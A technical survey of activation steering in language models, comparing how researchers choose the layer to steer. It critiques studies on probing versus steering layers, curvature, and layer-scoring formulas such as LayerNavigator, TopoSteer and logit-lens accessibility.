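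Suppose that at a given layer the behaviour changes by $g\,a$ and the capability loss is $c\,a^2$. A budget $B$ allows a coefficient of $\sqrt{B/c}$, so the largest change within the budget is

$$g\sqrt{\frac{B}{c}}.$$

With a limit on the points lost, the best layer is therefore the one with the highest $g/\sqrt{c}$, while a search on behaviour alone picks the highest $g$. For example, say a coefficient of 1 changes the behaviour by $g = 0.20$ and loses $c = 4$ points at layer 13, but changes it by 0.17 and loses 2 points at layer 15. A search on behaviour alone picks layer 13. If the limit is 3 points, however, the largest coefficient allowed at layer 13 is 0.87, which changes the behaviour by 0.17, while layer 15 allows 1.22, which changes it by 0.21.

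These numbers are invented, and benchmark accuracy may not follow the square law. Raj did not measure capability at the rejected layers, so we can't tell from the study how much the order of the steps worsened the result.

There is also some evidence that the most effective layers are the least selective. Raj steered each behaviour at seven depths, with a relative strength of 0.20, and measured the effect on the other six behaviours. These side effects were largest at a depth of 0.42, where they averaged 0.036, compared with 0.006 to 0.016 at the other depths. The relative strength was the same at every depth, so it doesn't explain the peak. Most of the layers chosen for Llama and Mistral are close to 0.42.

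Searching all layers and coefficients jointly takes far more computation. Raj's benchmarks have 4,418 selection questions, so testing eight coefficients requires scoring about 35,000 questions per behaviour at one layer and about 318,000 at nine. One way to reduce this is to run the benchmarks only at the two or three layers with the largest behavioural effects. Another is to set a minimum standard during the layer scan. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) discards any setting at which the model completes fewer than 80% of its tasks. This removes badly damaging settings but does not favour the less damaging of two acceptable layers.

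### The curvature study

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, found a much less orderly pattern of best layers. They studied how a model's response changes when the steering vector itself changes slightly. If $L(v)$ is the average loss on a word that should begin the desired reply, the matrix

$$H = \nabla_v^2 L(v)$$

describes how sharply this loss curves in each direction. Along "sharp" directions, a tiny change to the vector can swing the output erratically. Along "flat" ones, it has a small and steady effect.

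To compare layers, they kept only the part of each CAA vector that lay along the flattest directions and rescaled it to the full vector's original length. The table shows the layer where the resulting vector pushed the smallest share of inputs the wrong way, along with that share.

| Task | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | 21 (0%) | 16 (50%) | 15 (47%) |
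| Less sycophancy | 14 (50%) | 14 (25%) | 19 (59%) |
| Less toxicity | 10 (36%) | 20 (63%) | 21 (66%) |
| Refusal | 20 (71%) | 10 (31%) | 8 (25%) |

Azizi and colleagues conclude that the best layer varies by task, but they tried only three layers for each entry. For sycophancy in Mistral they tried layers 19, 20 and 21, so they could not have found layer 13, which Raj chose for that behaviour. In 8 of the 12 entries, the best-performing layer was the earliest or latest one tried, which is the proportion expected from picking one of the three at random.

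The score is also crude. For refusal, it uses the probability that the reply begins with "I", which could start either "I can't help" or "I'd be happy to". The paper describes the score as a shift in probability, but its formula subtracts the probability of an opposite word, not the unsteered value. Taken literally, the formula could count an input as going the wrong way even when steering had helped.

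The study does show that a CAA vector can backfire. In Qwen2.5, a vector meant to strengthen refusal cut the refusal rate from 78% to 36–44%, depending on the layer. Removing the sharp part, which was only 1 to 5% of the vector's squared length, raised the rate to 88–98%. Azizi and colleagues built each vector from only 20 pairs, while Raj used at least 204, which may be one reason plain CAA did so much better in Raj's tests. Raj's results deserve more weight in choosing a layer because they come from a scan of every layer.

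### How the score affects the choice

Researchers score steering in three main ways, and each can miss something important.

| Score | What it takes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a multiple-choice answer | One forward pass per prompt | Endless or incoherent replies |
| Judged written replies | A pass for every token, plus a judge | Changes too small to alter the text |
| Side effects on benchmarks | Thousands of questions per setting | Damage to abilities outside the benchmarks |

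Raj chose every layer by answer probability and then tested three behaviours on written replies, which another language model scored from 0 to 4. Steering worked as intended for sycophancy, which averaged 2.29 without steering, 1.35 when steered against and 2.77 when steered towards. Steering against refusal reduced it, but steering towards it did not increase it. Hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whichever way Raj steered. Some steered replies from Llama 3.1 never ended, a problem that a multiple-choice test can't reveal. A different layer might have worked better for written replies, but Raj did not repeat the layer search on them.

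Tests of the same model can favour quite different layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, Raj's test put the best layer for sycophancy at 16, later than for any of the other six behaviours, while Bajwa and Poesio's yes-or-no test favoured layers 6 to 10. The two studies also used different vectors and examples, so the difference in scoring may not be the only cause.

Scores based on particular words may favour later layers. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that strong steering at middle and late layers promoted words more closely tied to the concept than steering at early layers did. A late layer could therefore score well on a word count without producing better replies. Word matching can also give a badly wrong estimate of how often a behaviour occurs. Azizi and colleagues' keyword test found refusals in 12% of unsteered Mistral's replies, while a language model judge found them in 52%.

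Differences in length can distort even a good judge's comparison of steered and unsteered replies. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared only the first 50 tokens because unsteered replies from Qwen3.6-27B were often much longer than steered ones.

Steering can have side effects that the chosen benchmarks miss. Raj's settings for the 3-point budget lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems outside the protected benchmarks, by an average of 10.2 points, though the test had only 64 questions and the drop was statistically clear in 14 of 56 cases. *Steering at the Source* reports that text can lose coherence before scores fall on a standard test of instruction-following. Coherence also broke down sooner when steering towards an extreme persona than when steering away from one, so the two directions need separate checks.

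### Signs of a layer too early or too late

A layer is too early if the behaviour has not formed there yet. Panickssery and colleagues plotted the activations of refusal examples in Llama 2 7B along their two main directions of variation. Refusing and complying answers did not separate at layer 9 but did at layer 10. A vector from a layer before the split is likely to promote unrelated words or change the style, and stronger steering may ruin the text before it changes the behaviour.

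The problem may depend more on the layer the vector comes from than on the layer where it is added. When Panickssery and colleagues took a vector from layer 13 and added it at other layers, it worked even better at some earlier layers than at layer 13. The same coefficient usually produces a larger change relative to the activations at earlier layers, which could explain some of the gain.

If the layer is too late, the vector represents the right thing, but the model has already used that information. The effect of the layer-13 vector dropped steeply at around layer 17, and the stream's gradual growth probably doesn't explain such a sudden drop. *Line of Sight* (2025) reports a clearer case in a model that describes images. Steering the image tokens had less effect at deeper layers, and erasing them after layer 12 barely affected the coherence of the description. By then, the model had moved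 the information it needed to other tokens.

Increasing the steering coefficient won't show which problem it is. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that, as the coefficient grows, the model's predictions stop depending on the prompt and reflect only the steering vector. A stream of words related to the concept at a high coefficient is therefore weak evidence that the layer is good.

A better test is to take a vector that works at a middle layer and add it at the failing layer, at the same relative strength. If the behaviour changes, steering can work at the failing layer, but that layer was a poor place to build the vector. If nothing changes at a late layer, the model has probably already used the information the vector was meant to alter.

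## Whether the best probing layer is also the best steering layer

A steering sweep takes much more computation than a probe sweep, so a common shortcut is to steer at the layer where a probe is most accurate. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested this shortcut in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* and concluded that it is a mistake. Their results show that this layer can be a bad place to steer, but their headline number greatly overstates how much worse steering usually is with the shortcut.

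### Emotion in three multimodal models

Wang and colleagues studied three "omni-modal" models, which process text, sound and images in one residual stream. They used 375 samples of five emotions. At each layer, they trained a linear probe to recognise the emotion. They then steered with the mean difference between emotional and neutral samples, after removing the two directions along which the whole dataset varied most. The steering vector was always 12% as long as the activation, so the growth of the residual stream can't explain the differences between layers. A separate classifier scored the emotion in the model's text.

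| Model | Layers in model | Best probing layer (relative depth) | Best steering layer (relative depth) | Correlation across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 (1.00) | 20 (0.74) | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 (0.81) | 15 (0.48) | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 (0.29) | 19 (0.54) | 0.36 |

Layer numbers start at 0, and relative depth is the layer number divided by that of the last layer.

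The best probing layers are scattered over most of the network, while the best steering layers all fall between 0.48 and 0.74 of its depth. Wang and colleagues call this steering band an "architectural invariant", but three models are too few to support that claim. Three layers picked at random would fall within a band that narrow about one time in six. It's also unclear whether steering worked in MiniCPM-o. When they steered four of its layers together, the probability of joy rose by only 0.022, with a 95% interval from −0.064 to 0.122, so its best steering layer may just be the highest point of a noisy curve.

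Before the experiment, a split between the best probing and steering layers was defined as either a correlation below 0.30 between probe accuracy and steering effect or peaks at least five layers apart. The correlation was above 0.30 in all three models, so layers with better probes tended to steer somewhat better. The case for a split therefore depends on the distance between the peaks.

The distance between the two peaks is unreliable when a curve is nearly flat at the top. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the probe had already reached 95% of its best accuracy at layer 20, where steering peaked. The probes for this model were also trained on sound or images and tested on classifying text, so an ordinary text probe might not have peaked at the last layer.

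### Where the 26-fold figure comes from

Wang and colleagues report that steering in the right place was about 26 times as effective as steering at the best probing layer. They measured this on 30 prompts while steering Qwen2.5-Omni towards joy.

| Layers steered | Change in probability of joy | 95% interval | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 together | +0.549 | 0.393 to 0.693 | −0.098 |
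| 18 only | +0.152 | −0.004 to 0.313 | −0.067 |
| 27 only | +0.021 | −0.078 to 0.128 | +0.019 |

The 26-fold gap is 0.549 divided by 0.021, which compares steering four layers with steering one. Moving a single push from layer 27 to layer 18 accounts for a factor of about 7, and steering four layers instead of one accounts for another 3.6. In absolute terms, the move to layer 18 added 0.131 and the extra layers added 0.397, although Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to position. Each of the four layers received the full 12% push, so the model received up to four times as much steering. A fairer comparison would have split one 12% push among the four layers, at 3% each.

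Even the factor of 7 is very uncertain, because its denominator, the measured effect at layer 27, is close to zero. If the true effect there were 0.128, the top of its interval, the effect at layer 18 would be only 1.2 times as large. A larger sweep, with 20 prompts and five random seeds at each layer, gives firmer evidence. Joy peaked at layer 18 (+0.194), anger at layer 17 (+0.079) and sadness at layer 20 (+0.040), and the effects at layers 25 to 27 were near zero. So layer 18 is probably much better than layer 27 for joy, but by an unknown factor.

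Layer 27 is also a weak baseline because it is the last layer, so no later block can process the change that steering makes. Many researchers would have ruled it out without an experiment.

The size of the effect also depends on the judge. When GPT-5.5 scored a larger set of 150 prompts, the four-layer effect was 0.246 for joy and about 0.02 for both sadness and anger, so the evidence is mostly about joy.

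### Readability times plasticity

To explain the split, Wang and colleagues used the logit lens to follow the word for the target emotion through Qwen2.5-Omni. The word's median rank in the vocabulary was around 10,000 up to layer 22, then jumped to the top two at layer 23. Steering worked best shortly before layer 23, where the emotion was already readable but the output word was not yet fixed.

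They turn this into a formula with two factors. Readability is how far the probe's accuracy at layer $\ell$ exceeds a threshold $\theta$. Plasticity is the number of layers left to act on the push, less a minimum $\tau$:

$$\text{steer}(\ell) \propto \max(0,\ \text{probe}(\ell) - \theta) \times \max(0,\ L_{\max} - \ell - \tau).$$

Suppose $L_{\max} = 27$, $\theta = 0.50$ and $\tau = 0$, and the probe scores 0.60 at layer 20 and 0.62 at layer 26. The formula gives $0.10 \times 7 = 0.70$ at layer 20 and $0.12 \times 1 = 0.12$ at layer 26. Layer 20 gets a much higher value despite its slightly lower probe score because more layers come after it.

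Wang and colleagues fitted $\theta$ and $\tau$ separately for each model. The formula predicted a steering peak at layer 20 in Qwen2.5-Omni, which was correct, and at layer 16 in Phi-4, which was one layer too late. In MiniCPM-o it predicted layer 10, but the measured peak was layer 19. The two successes are weak evidence because each fit had two adjustable parameters to match one peak.

The miss is more informative because no choice of $\theta$ and $\tau$ could have avoided it. Plasticity always falls with depth, and readability is highest at the probe's best layer, so the formula can't put the steering peak later than the probing peak. Wang and colleagues suggest that the formula is missing a third factor, the minimum depth at which steering works in a given model. MiniCPM-o's measured peak could also be wrong, since the model responded so weakly to steering.

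### Speech models

Results from speech recognition are mixed. In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) tried to reduce speech recognisers' errors on some groups of speakers by steering activations towards those of a group with fewer errors. For each of 24 layers, they measured how accurately a probe predicted the speaker's group, and compared this with the largest reduction in word errors from steering at that layer.

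In Whisper, with male and female speakers, the rank correlation between probing and steering performance across layers was 0.004. Probing peaked at layer 9 and steering at layer 23. In HuBERT, with age groups, the correlation was 0.643, and probing peaked at layer 13 and steering at layer 12. Bourrel and colleagues conclude that probes can narrow the search in some settings but that they provide no general rule.

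Noise may explain part of the difference. Whisper's error rates for men and women differed by only 0.76 percentage points, so steering had little to correct, and ranking layers by such small improvements would be close to random. HuBERT's error rates differed by 9.9 points between age groups, but none of the 22 retested settings cut errors by as much as 0.7 points.

They also found that a probe is a poor check on whether steering has worked. When a third model, Wav2Vec2, was steered at layer 4, the next layer's probe assigned nearly 100% of clips to the target group, up from 8%, but word errors increased slightly. By the last layer, the probe's results with and without steering differed by less than one point.

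### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models start from masked or corrupted text and refine all positions at once over many steps. Two of the diffusion models in *Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026), MDLM and SEDD, share a 12-layer architecture and training data but differ in their training loss. MDLM uses an "absorbing" loss, based on filling in masked tokens, and SEDD uses a "score-entropy" loss.

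Zhou and colleagues steered three neighbouring layers at a time and measured how much they could shift the share of positive texts. In MDLM, the shift was 74 points at layers 5 to 7 and fell steadily to 60 points at layers 9 to 11, although the sentiment probe peaked at layer 8. In SEDD, it was 39 points at layers 5 to 7 and 91 points at layers 8 to 10, close to the probe's peak at layer 11. They conclude that the training loss determines whether the best layers for probing and steering coincide.

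That is a hypothesis, because only one small model was tested for each loss. The split in MDLM is also not very clear, since its probe scored 84.0% at layer 7 and 84.7% at layer 8, and layers 5 to 7 were the earliest that Zhou and colleagues steered.

They explain MDLM's result by "causal distance to output", meaning that an earlier push passes through more blocks, which amplify it. This is close to Wang's plasticity, but SEDD doesn't fit either explanation. It has as many blocks after each layer as MDLM does, yet steering works far better in its late layers. Steering also worked best late in LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model with an absorbing loss, where the effect was strongest at layer 26 of 32. The number of remaining layers therefore can't be the main factor in every model.

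### Patching instead of adding

*Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) used a different intervention, activation patching, which replaces the activations at a few tokens with those from another sentence. The models had to say who leaves in sentences such as "John promised Mary to leave". In two base models, patching corrected the most answers within two layers of the best probing layer. In two instruction-tuned models, it worked best ten layers after the best probing layer, at layer 26 rather than 16 in one and 27 rather than 17 in the other. Instruction tuning may therefore move the layer where a model uses information without moving the layer where a probe reads it best. However, the study includes only one matched pair of a base model and its tuned version, and the test has only 48 sentences.

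Lu and colleagues also tried ordinary steering at the best probing layer of the smaller tuned model. Adding either the probe's direction or the mean difference didn't correct any wrong answers at any strength. They didn't try layer 26, so the failure could be due to the layer or the method.

### Same layer, different direction

Someone who follows the shortcut often takes the direction from the probe as well as the layer. The steering vector in *Stories in Space*, which had no effect on behaviour from layer 9, consisted of probe weights, so the layer may not have been the only problem. (The same weights did have an effect when added at a range of layers.)

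Sadeghi and Becker separated the choice of layer from the choice of direction by fixing the layer and varying the direction within the family $w_\lambda$ introduced earlier. Small $\lambda$ gives a discriminant, built to separate the classes with as little overlap as possible, and large $\lambda$ gives the mean difference, $\Delta\mu$. They expressed $\lambda$ in units of $\tau$, here the average variance per coordinate within a class, to make it comparable across models.

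They compared all directions at the same side effect, which they measured as the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence on a set $N$ of 200 neutral sentences:

$$K = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} \text{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_T(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

Here $p_0$ and $p_T$ are the model's next-token probabilities without and with steering. $K$ is zero if steering leaves the predictions unchanged. The strength of each direction was chosen so that $K$ matched the value the mean difference produced at a relative strength of 0.1, or 0.01 in Gemma.

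At the main layer studied, the best probes were near $\lambda = \tau$, while the best steering directions were between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$, closer to the mean difference. Across ten depths in three models, for both truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probe in 59 of 60 cases. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of the Llama model, where steering hardly worked. Finding a better layer therefore does not turn a probe's weights into a good steering vector.

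When Sadeghi and Becker trained sentiment probes on the same prompts they steered, the direction at $\lambda = \tau$ steered only 22 to 54% as strongly as the mean difference. This weakens an apparent exception from an earlier test, in which the best sentiment probes steered about as well as the mean difference but had been trained on longer texts than the steered prompts.

### Why a good classifier can be a poor push

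A classifier can use a coordinate that has nothing to do with the concept, because that coordinate helps it cancel noise. Suppose an activation has two coordinates,

$$h_1 = c + n, \qquad h_2 = 0.1\,n,$$

where $c$ is $+1$ for a true answer and $-1$ for a false one, and $n$ is noise that averages zero in both classes. The noise can make $h_1$ misleading, but $h_1 - 10h_2 = c$ exactly. The direction $w = (1, -10)$ is therefore a perfect classifier, and most of its weight is on a coordinate that carries only noise.

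The mean difference is $(2, 0)$, which lies entirely along $h_1$. If the model's later layers read truthfulness from $h_1$, adding a steering vector of length 1 along the mean difference changes $h_1$ by 1. A vector of the same length along $w$, the perfect classifier, changes $h_1$ by only $1/\sqrt{101}$, or about 0.1, and mostly changes $h_2$.

The same holds with thousands of coordinates. Let $\pi$ be the share of positive examples, $\Sigma_W$ the covariance within the classes, and $\Sigma_h$ the covariance of all activations, which equals $\Sigma_W + \pi(1-\pi)\Delta\mu\Delta\mu^\top$. The discriminant is $w = \Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu$. If $m = w^\top\Delta\mu$ is the gap between the average probe scores of the two classes, then

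$$\Sigma_h w = \Sigma_W w + \pi(1-\pi)\,m\,\Delta\mu = \big(1 + \pi(1-\pi)\,m\big)\,\Delta\mu.$$

The left side lists how strongly each coordinate covaries with the probe's score. The bracket on the right is a single number, so this list is proportional to the mean difference. The probe's weights are used to measure the concept, while the mean difference describes how activations change when the concept changes.

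This doesn't guarantee that the model uses the mean difference. But if behaviour responds only to the part of a push that lies along $\Delta\mu$, the effects of two directions at the same $K$ should satisfy

$$\frac{S(w)}{S(\Delta\mu)} \approx \frac{a_w}{a_{\Delta\mu}}\,\cos(w, \Delta\mu),$$

where $S$ is the steering effect and $a$ is the strength that each direction can have within the limit on side effects. The probe directions had cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, and the limit allowed them only 1.3 to 1.5 times the strength. A cosine of 0.25 and a strength of 1.3 would give about a third of the effect. Across the family, the correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.91 to 1.00.

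The formula was less accurate about the size of the ratio. For truthfulness, it predicted 0.38 for the Llama model at $\lambda = \tau$, and the measured ratio was 0.21. For Gemma, it predicted 0.33, and the measured ratio was 0.64. Sadeghi and Becker attribute Gemma's result to a large part of its mean difference that neither separates the classes nor steers. The mean difference is still a better starting point than the probe's weights, even though it can contain parts like this.

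### Flat probe curves, peaked steering curves

Sadeghi and Becker's sweep also shows that choosing a steering layer by probe score can miss large differences in steering effect when the steering direction is the mean difference at every layer. From three-eighths of the way through the models onward, the probe's AUROC for each model and concept varied by at most 0.04, while the steering effect varied far more. For truthfulness in the Llama model, the probe scored 0.946 at layer 10 and 0.948 at layer 20, but the steering effect was seven times as large at layer 10 (0.455 versus 0.065).

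| Concept | Model | Best probing layer | Best steering layer | Share of the best steering effect at the best probing layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama-3.1-8B | 14 | 10 | 73% |
| Truthfulness | Qwen3.5-9B | 16 | 14 | 94% |
| Truthfulness | Gemma-3-12B | 24 | 21 | 68% |
| Sentiment | Llama-3.1-8B | 14 | 28 | 75% |
| Sentiment | Qwen3.5-9B | 18 | 28 | 77% |
| Sentiment | Gemma-3-12B | 21 | 24 | 76% |

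The shortcut lost between 6 and 32% of the best effect, which is a real loss but far smaller than a factor of 26. It did this well partly because these probes happened to peak near the middle of the models. If the truthfulness probe for Llama had peaked at layer 28, the steering effect would have been 0.011. In *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026), another measure of how well the classes separate did about as well, and the layer it ranked first gave a median of 83% of the best layer's improvement.

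The comparison between layers is less strict than the comparison between directions, because each layer had its own limit on side effects. That limit was set by the side effects the mean difference caused at that layer at the standard strength. The table therefore compares layers at equal relative strength, and steering at some layers may have disturbed the model more than at others.

In all three models, the best layer for steering sentiment came after the best layer for probing it, which Wang's formula does not allow. The choice of score may partly explain this. Sadeghi and Becker measured sentiment by the probability that the next token was a word such as "great" or "awful", and such scores may favour late layers. Their truthfulness score compared the probabilities of whole answers and favoured earlier layers.

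### What a probe sweep can narrow down

A probe sweep is most useful for ruling out early layers. In all six rows of the table, the layer with the lowest AUROC was also the worst for steering. Dropping every layer whose AUROC was more than 0.02 below the best would have removed 22 of the 60 candidates and kept the best steering layer in every case. The 0.02 cut-off was chosen with hindsight, so it needs testing on other models before anyone relies on it.

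The probe should be simple, because a very powerful one would rule out almost no layers. According to *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), a nonlinear probe could detect one type of pattern at layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B, while the model's output step couldn't decode it until layer 19.

Probe accuracy gives little guidance on which of the remaining layers to steer, and always choosing the earliest or latest layer on the plateau doesn't help. Choosing the earliest layer within 0.01 of the best AUROC would have given 94 to 100% of the best steering effect for truthfulness, but only 26 to 53% for sentiment. Each remaining layer needs to be tested by steering with the mean difference computed at that layer.

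## Predicting the best steering layer without a sweep

Building a steering vector already produces activations at every layer. Several recent methods use those activations to score each layer and steer at the highest-scoring one, without running any steering tests. Other methods learn which layer suits each input, but they need the results of steering tests as training data.

Most of these scores measure either how far apart the two classes of examples are or how consistent the change from one class to the other is across examples. One method checks whether the model's output step can already decode the concept. None of them measures how later layers respond to an added vector, so each assumes that what it measures predicts which layer is best to steer.

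For pair $i$, let $a_i^+$ be the activation for the answer that shows the behaviour, $a_i^-$ the activation for the answer that doesn't, and $\delta_i = a_i^+ - a_i^-$ their difference. The mean difference over all $N$ pairs is $v$.

### LayerNavigator and d′

Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LayerNavigator*, give each layer the score

$$S = D + C.$$

The first term, discriminability, measures how well the classes separate along $v$. Let $g$ be the gap between the two class averages in that direction, and $s^2$ the variance within a class, averaged over both classes. Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TOPOSTEER*, test LayerNavigator against a score of their own. With equal numbers of examples in each class, the formula they give for discriminability reduces to

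$$D = \frac{g^2/4}{g^2/4 + s^2},$$

which is the share of the variance along $v$ that lies between the classes. The second term, consistency, is the average cosine between each pair's difference and the mean difference:

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos(\delta_i, v).$$

The score equals 1 if all the differences point the same way. The method first rescales each coordinate using its mean and standard deviation at that layer, so that a few large coordinates don't dominate.

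Using discriminability to score layers assumes that steering works best where the classes are easiest to tell apart, which is close to the shortcut of steering at the best probing layer. Using consistency assumes that a mean difference works best where it represents each example well. Adding the two terms gives equal weight to a 0.1 change in either, which doesn't follow from either assumption. The score takes almost no extra compute because it reuses the activations collected for the steering vector. Sun and colleagues designed it mainly for steering several layers at once, where there are too many combinations to test, and they report better results than existing strategies.

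The discriminability index $d'$ comes from signal detection theory, where the usual formula is

$$d' = \frac{g}{s}.$$

Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Predictable Steering*, a paper at the 2026 ICML conference, report that $d'$ reliably identified the best steering layer on five multiple-choice datasets. They used one model, Gemma-2-9B-IT. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula for $D$ by $s^2$ gives

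$$D = \frac{d'^2}{d'^2 + 4}.$$

So $D$ always increases with $d'$, and the two measures rank layers identically when computed on the same activations. The rankings can differ only because LayerNavigator rescales the coordinates.

Hundia and colleagues also found that, on datasets with a high $d'$, the position of a generated token along the mean difference predicted whether steering would succeed on that example. *Sweep Less, Steer More* repeated both tests on open-ended replies. Choosing layers by $d'$ still worked, though how well depended on which token supplied the training activations. Position along the mean difference, however, did not reliably predict success on individual examples. The paper suggests that some apparent links between geometry and steering may come from the simplicity of multiple-choice questions. Most of the evidence for the other scores also comes from questions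 with one-word answers.

### Prompt-boundary alignment

*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* scores each layer by how well the differences agree with one another. The score is their average pairwise cosine,

$$A = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j} \cos(\delta_i, \delta_j),$$

computed at the last token of the prompt, before the reply begins. This measure is closely related to consistency. If $R$ is the length of the average of the differences after rescaling each to length 1, then

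$$A = \frac{N R^2 - 1}{N - 1},$$

which is close to $R^2$ when $N$ is large. Consistency is close to $R$ when the differences have similar lengths. On the same activations, then, the two should rank layers in nearly the same order. The identity also makes the score cheap. The study used 500 differences per concept, so the average of 500 unit vectors replaces 124,750 pairwise cosines.

The method narrows the search to the 15 layers with the highest alignment, then looks for the best layer and strength among them by generating replies for a language model to judge. The steering vectors come from the tokens of the reply, because those vectors steered better than ones from the prompt's last token. Across three model families, the search needed 39.8% fewer trials to reach 95% of the best score it found, compared with a search over all layers. Part of that saving may come from leaving out the first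 and last few layers. This is still the most realistic test of any of the scores, because it used written replies and allowed each layer its own strength.

### The opposite-sign criterion

Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, sort layers into those worth steering and those to leave alone. Let $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ be the average activations of the two classes at a layer, and $\hat d$ one direction used for the whole model. They steer every layer where

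$$(\mu_+ \cdot \hat d)\,(\mu_- \cdot \hat d) < 0,$$

meaning that the class averages fall on opposite sides of zero. The cost is two averages and two dot products per layer.

The criterion depends on where zero is. Class averages of 2 and −2 pass, while averages of 5 and 1 fail, although both pairs are 4 apart. This makes some sense for Dang and Ngo's method, which rotates activations around the origin. Ordinary steering adds a vector whose length and direction are the same wherever zero is, so there's little reason to use the criterion for it.

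Dang and Ngo report that their method kept about 100% of the models' accuracy on standard benchmarks. They used five benchmarks of 100 questions each, which is too few to detect a loss of about one percentage point. The result also reflects two changes together, because their rotation keeps the length of each activation fixed and their criterion limits which layers are rotated.

### The Linear Accessibility Profile

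*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* starts from the model's output instead of the geometry of the examples. It applies the logit lens at each layer and counts how often the top token is the right answer. If $t_i$ is the right next token for prompt $i$ and $h_i^{(\ell)}$ the activation at layer $\ell$,

$$A_{\text{lin}}(\ell) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_t \left(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_i^{(\ell)})\right)_t = t_i\right].$$

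The full profile adds two diagnostics. One is the probe gap, or how much more accurate the output step becomes after a small trained network corrects the activation. A large gap means the information is present in a form the output step can't decode. The other is how much a little random noise at that layer changes the output. Only $A_{\text{lin}}$ is used to choose the layer, and computing it takes one forward pass per prompt and no training.

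The argument for $A_{\text{lin}}$ depends on the output step being roughly linear. If so, adding $v$ to an activation changes the token scores by about what the output step would give for $v$ alone. Steering should then work at layers where the concept already lines up with the right output tokens.

The study tested this by steering towards a word, such as a number or a country, at every layer and measuring the change in that word's probability. Within each task, it computed the rank correlation between $A_{\text{lin}}$ and the steering effect across layers, and it reported values from 0.63 to 0.92 over several models. In Gemma-2-2B, steering at the layer with the highest $A_{\text{lin}}$ came close to the best possible result in four of five tasks. In a separate demonstration on the same 26-layer model, steering with a vector at layer 22 changed answers from "London" to "Paris", while steering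 at the middle layer had no effect.

Those correlations are inflated because both $A_{\text{lin}}$ and the steering effect rise with depth. In Gemma-2-2B, $A_{\text{lin}}$ was zero for all five tasks up to layer 15 and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. Any measure that rises with depth would correlate with an effect that does too. Controlling for layer number reduced the pooled correlation from 0.78 to 0.51. For the task about capitals and countries, it fell to 0.37, which was not statistically significant. In three of the five tasks, sensitivity to random noise had a negative correlation with steering that was stronger than the correlation between $A_{\text{lin}}$ and steering.

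The score also applies only where the right answer is a single known token. It suits vectors that promote one word, but not those for honesty or sycophancy, which have no single right next token. For refusal, the same study steered a small Llama model at its middle layer, citing how well the classes separated there.

$A_{\text{lin}}$ can also be used to decide whether a concept is worth steering at all. Across 24 concepts with matched prompts and two possible answers each, its highest value over the layers correlated with the largest steering effect at 0.86 to 0.91. Across concepts that differed in format and number of answers, the correlation was only 0.18.

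### TopoSteer and the length of a tree

Nguyen and colleagues score a layer by how widely its differences are spread out. They treat the differences $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_N$ as points, after the same rescaling of coordinates that LayerNavigator uses, and join them with the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of straight lines that connects every point to the rest. The score is the total length of those lines,

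$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{e \in \text{tree}} \text{length}(e),$$

and the layer with the longest tree wins. The method needs no extra forward passes. With 700 pairs, it has to compute 244,650 distances per layer, which is a small job next to running the model.

Two invented layers show how this can contradict LayerNavigator. Each layer has two coordinates and four pairs of answers. In both layers, every answer without the behaviour has the activation $(0, 0)$, so each pair's difference equals the activation of the answer with the behaviour.

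| | Differences |
|---|---|
| Layer A | (5, 0), (3, 0), (4, 1), (4, −1) |
| Layer B | (7, 0), (1, 0), (4, 3), (4, −3) |

The mean difference is $(4, 0)$ in both, so $g = 4$ and $g^2/4 = 4$. We skip the rescaling at first to keep the arithmetic short.

Discriminability depends only on the first coordinate. In layer A, its values for the behaviour class are 5, 3, 4 and 4, with a variance of 0.5. The other class has no variance, so $s^2 = 0.25$ and $D = 4/4.25 = 0.94$. In layer B, the behaviour class has a variance of 4.5, so $s^2 = 2.25$ and $D = 4/6.25 = 0.64$.

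Consistency is the average cosine with $(4, 0)$. In layer A, the cosines are 1, 1, $4/\sqrt{17}$ and $4/\sqrt{17}$, which average 0.985. In layer B, they are 1, 1, $4/5$ and $4/5$, which average 0.90.

The four points in layer A form a diamond with sides of length $\sqrt{2}$. The tree connects them using three of those sides, so $\mathcal{L} = 3\sqrt{2} \approx 4.24$. The sides of the diamond in layer B are three times as long, so $\mathcal{L} \approx 12.73$.

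| Score | Layer A | Layer B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayerNavigator, $D + C$ | 1.93 | 1.54 | A |
| TopoSteer, $\mathcal{L}$ | 4.24 | 12.73 | B |

Rescaling the coordinates first, as both methods do, changes the tree lengths to 5.09 and 7.00 and leaves both choices the same.

Nguyen and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the class averages stay fixed and the variation between examples grows by a factor $\sigma$, the tree gets $\sigma$ times as long, while discriminability falls as

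$$D(\sigma) = \frac{B}{B + \sigma^2 W},$$

where $B$ and $W$ are the variation between and within the classes. The theorem shows that the two scores can disagree. It doesn't show that the layer with the longer tree steers better, and the example gives no reason to expect that, since both layers have exactly the same steering vector.

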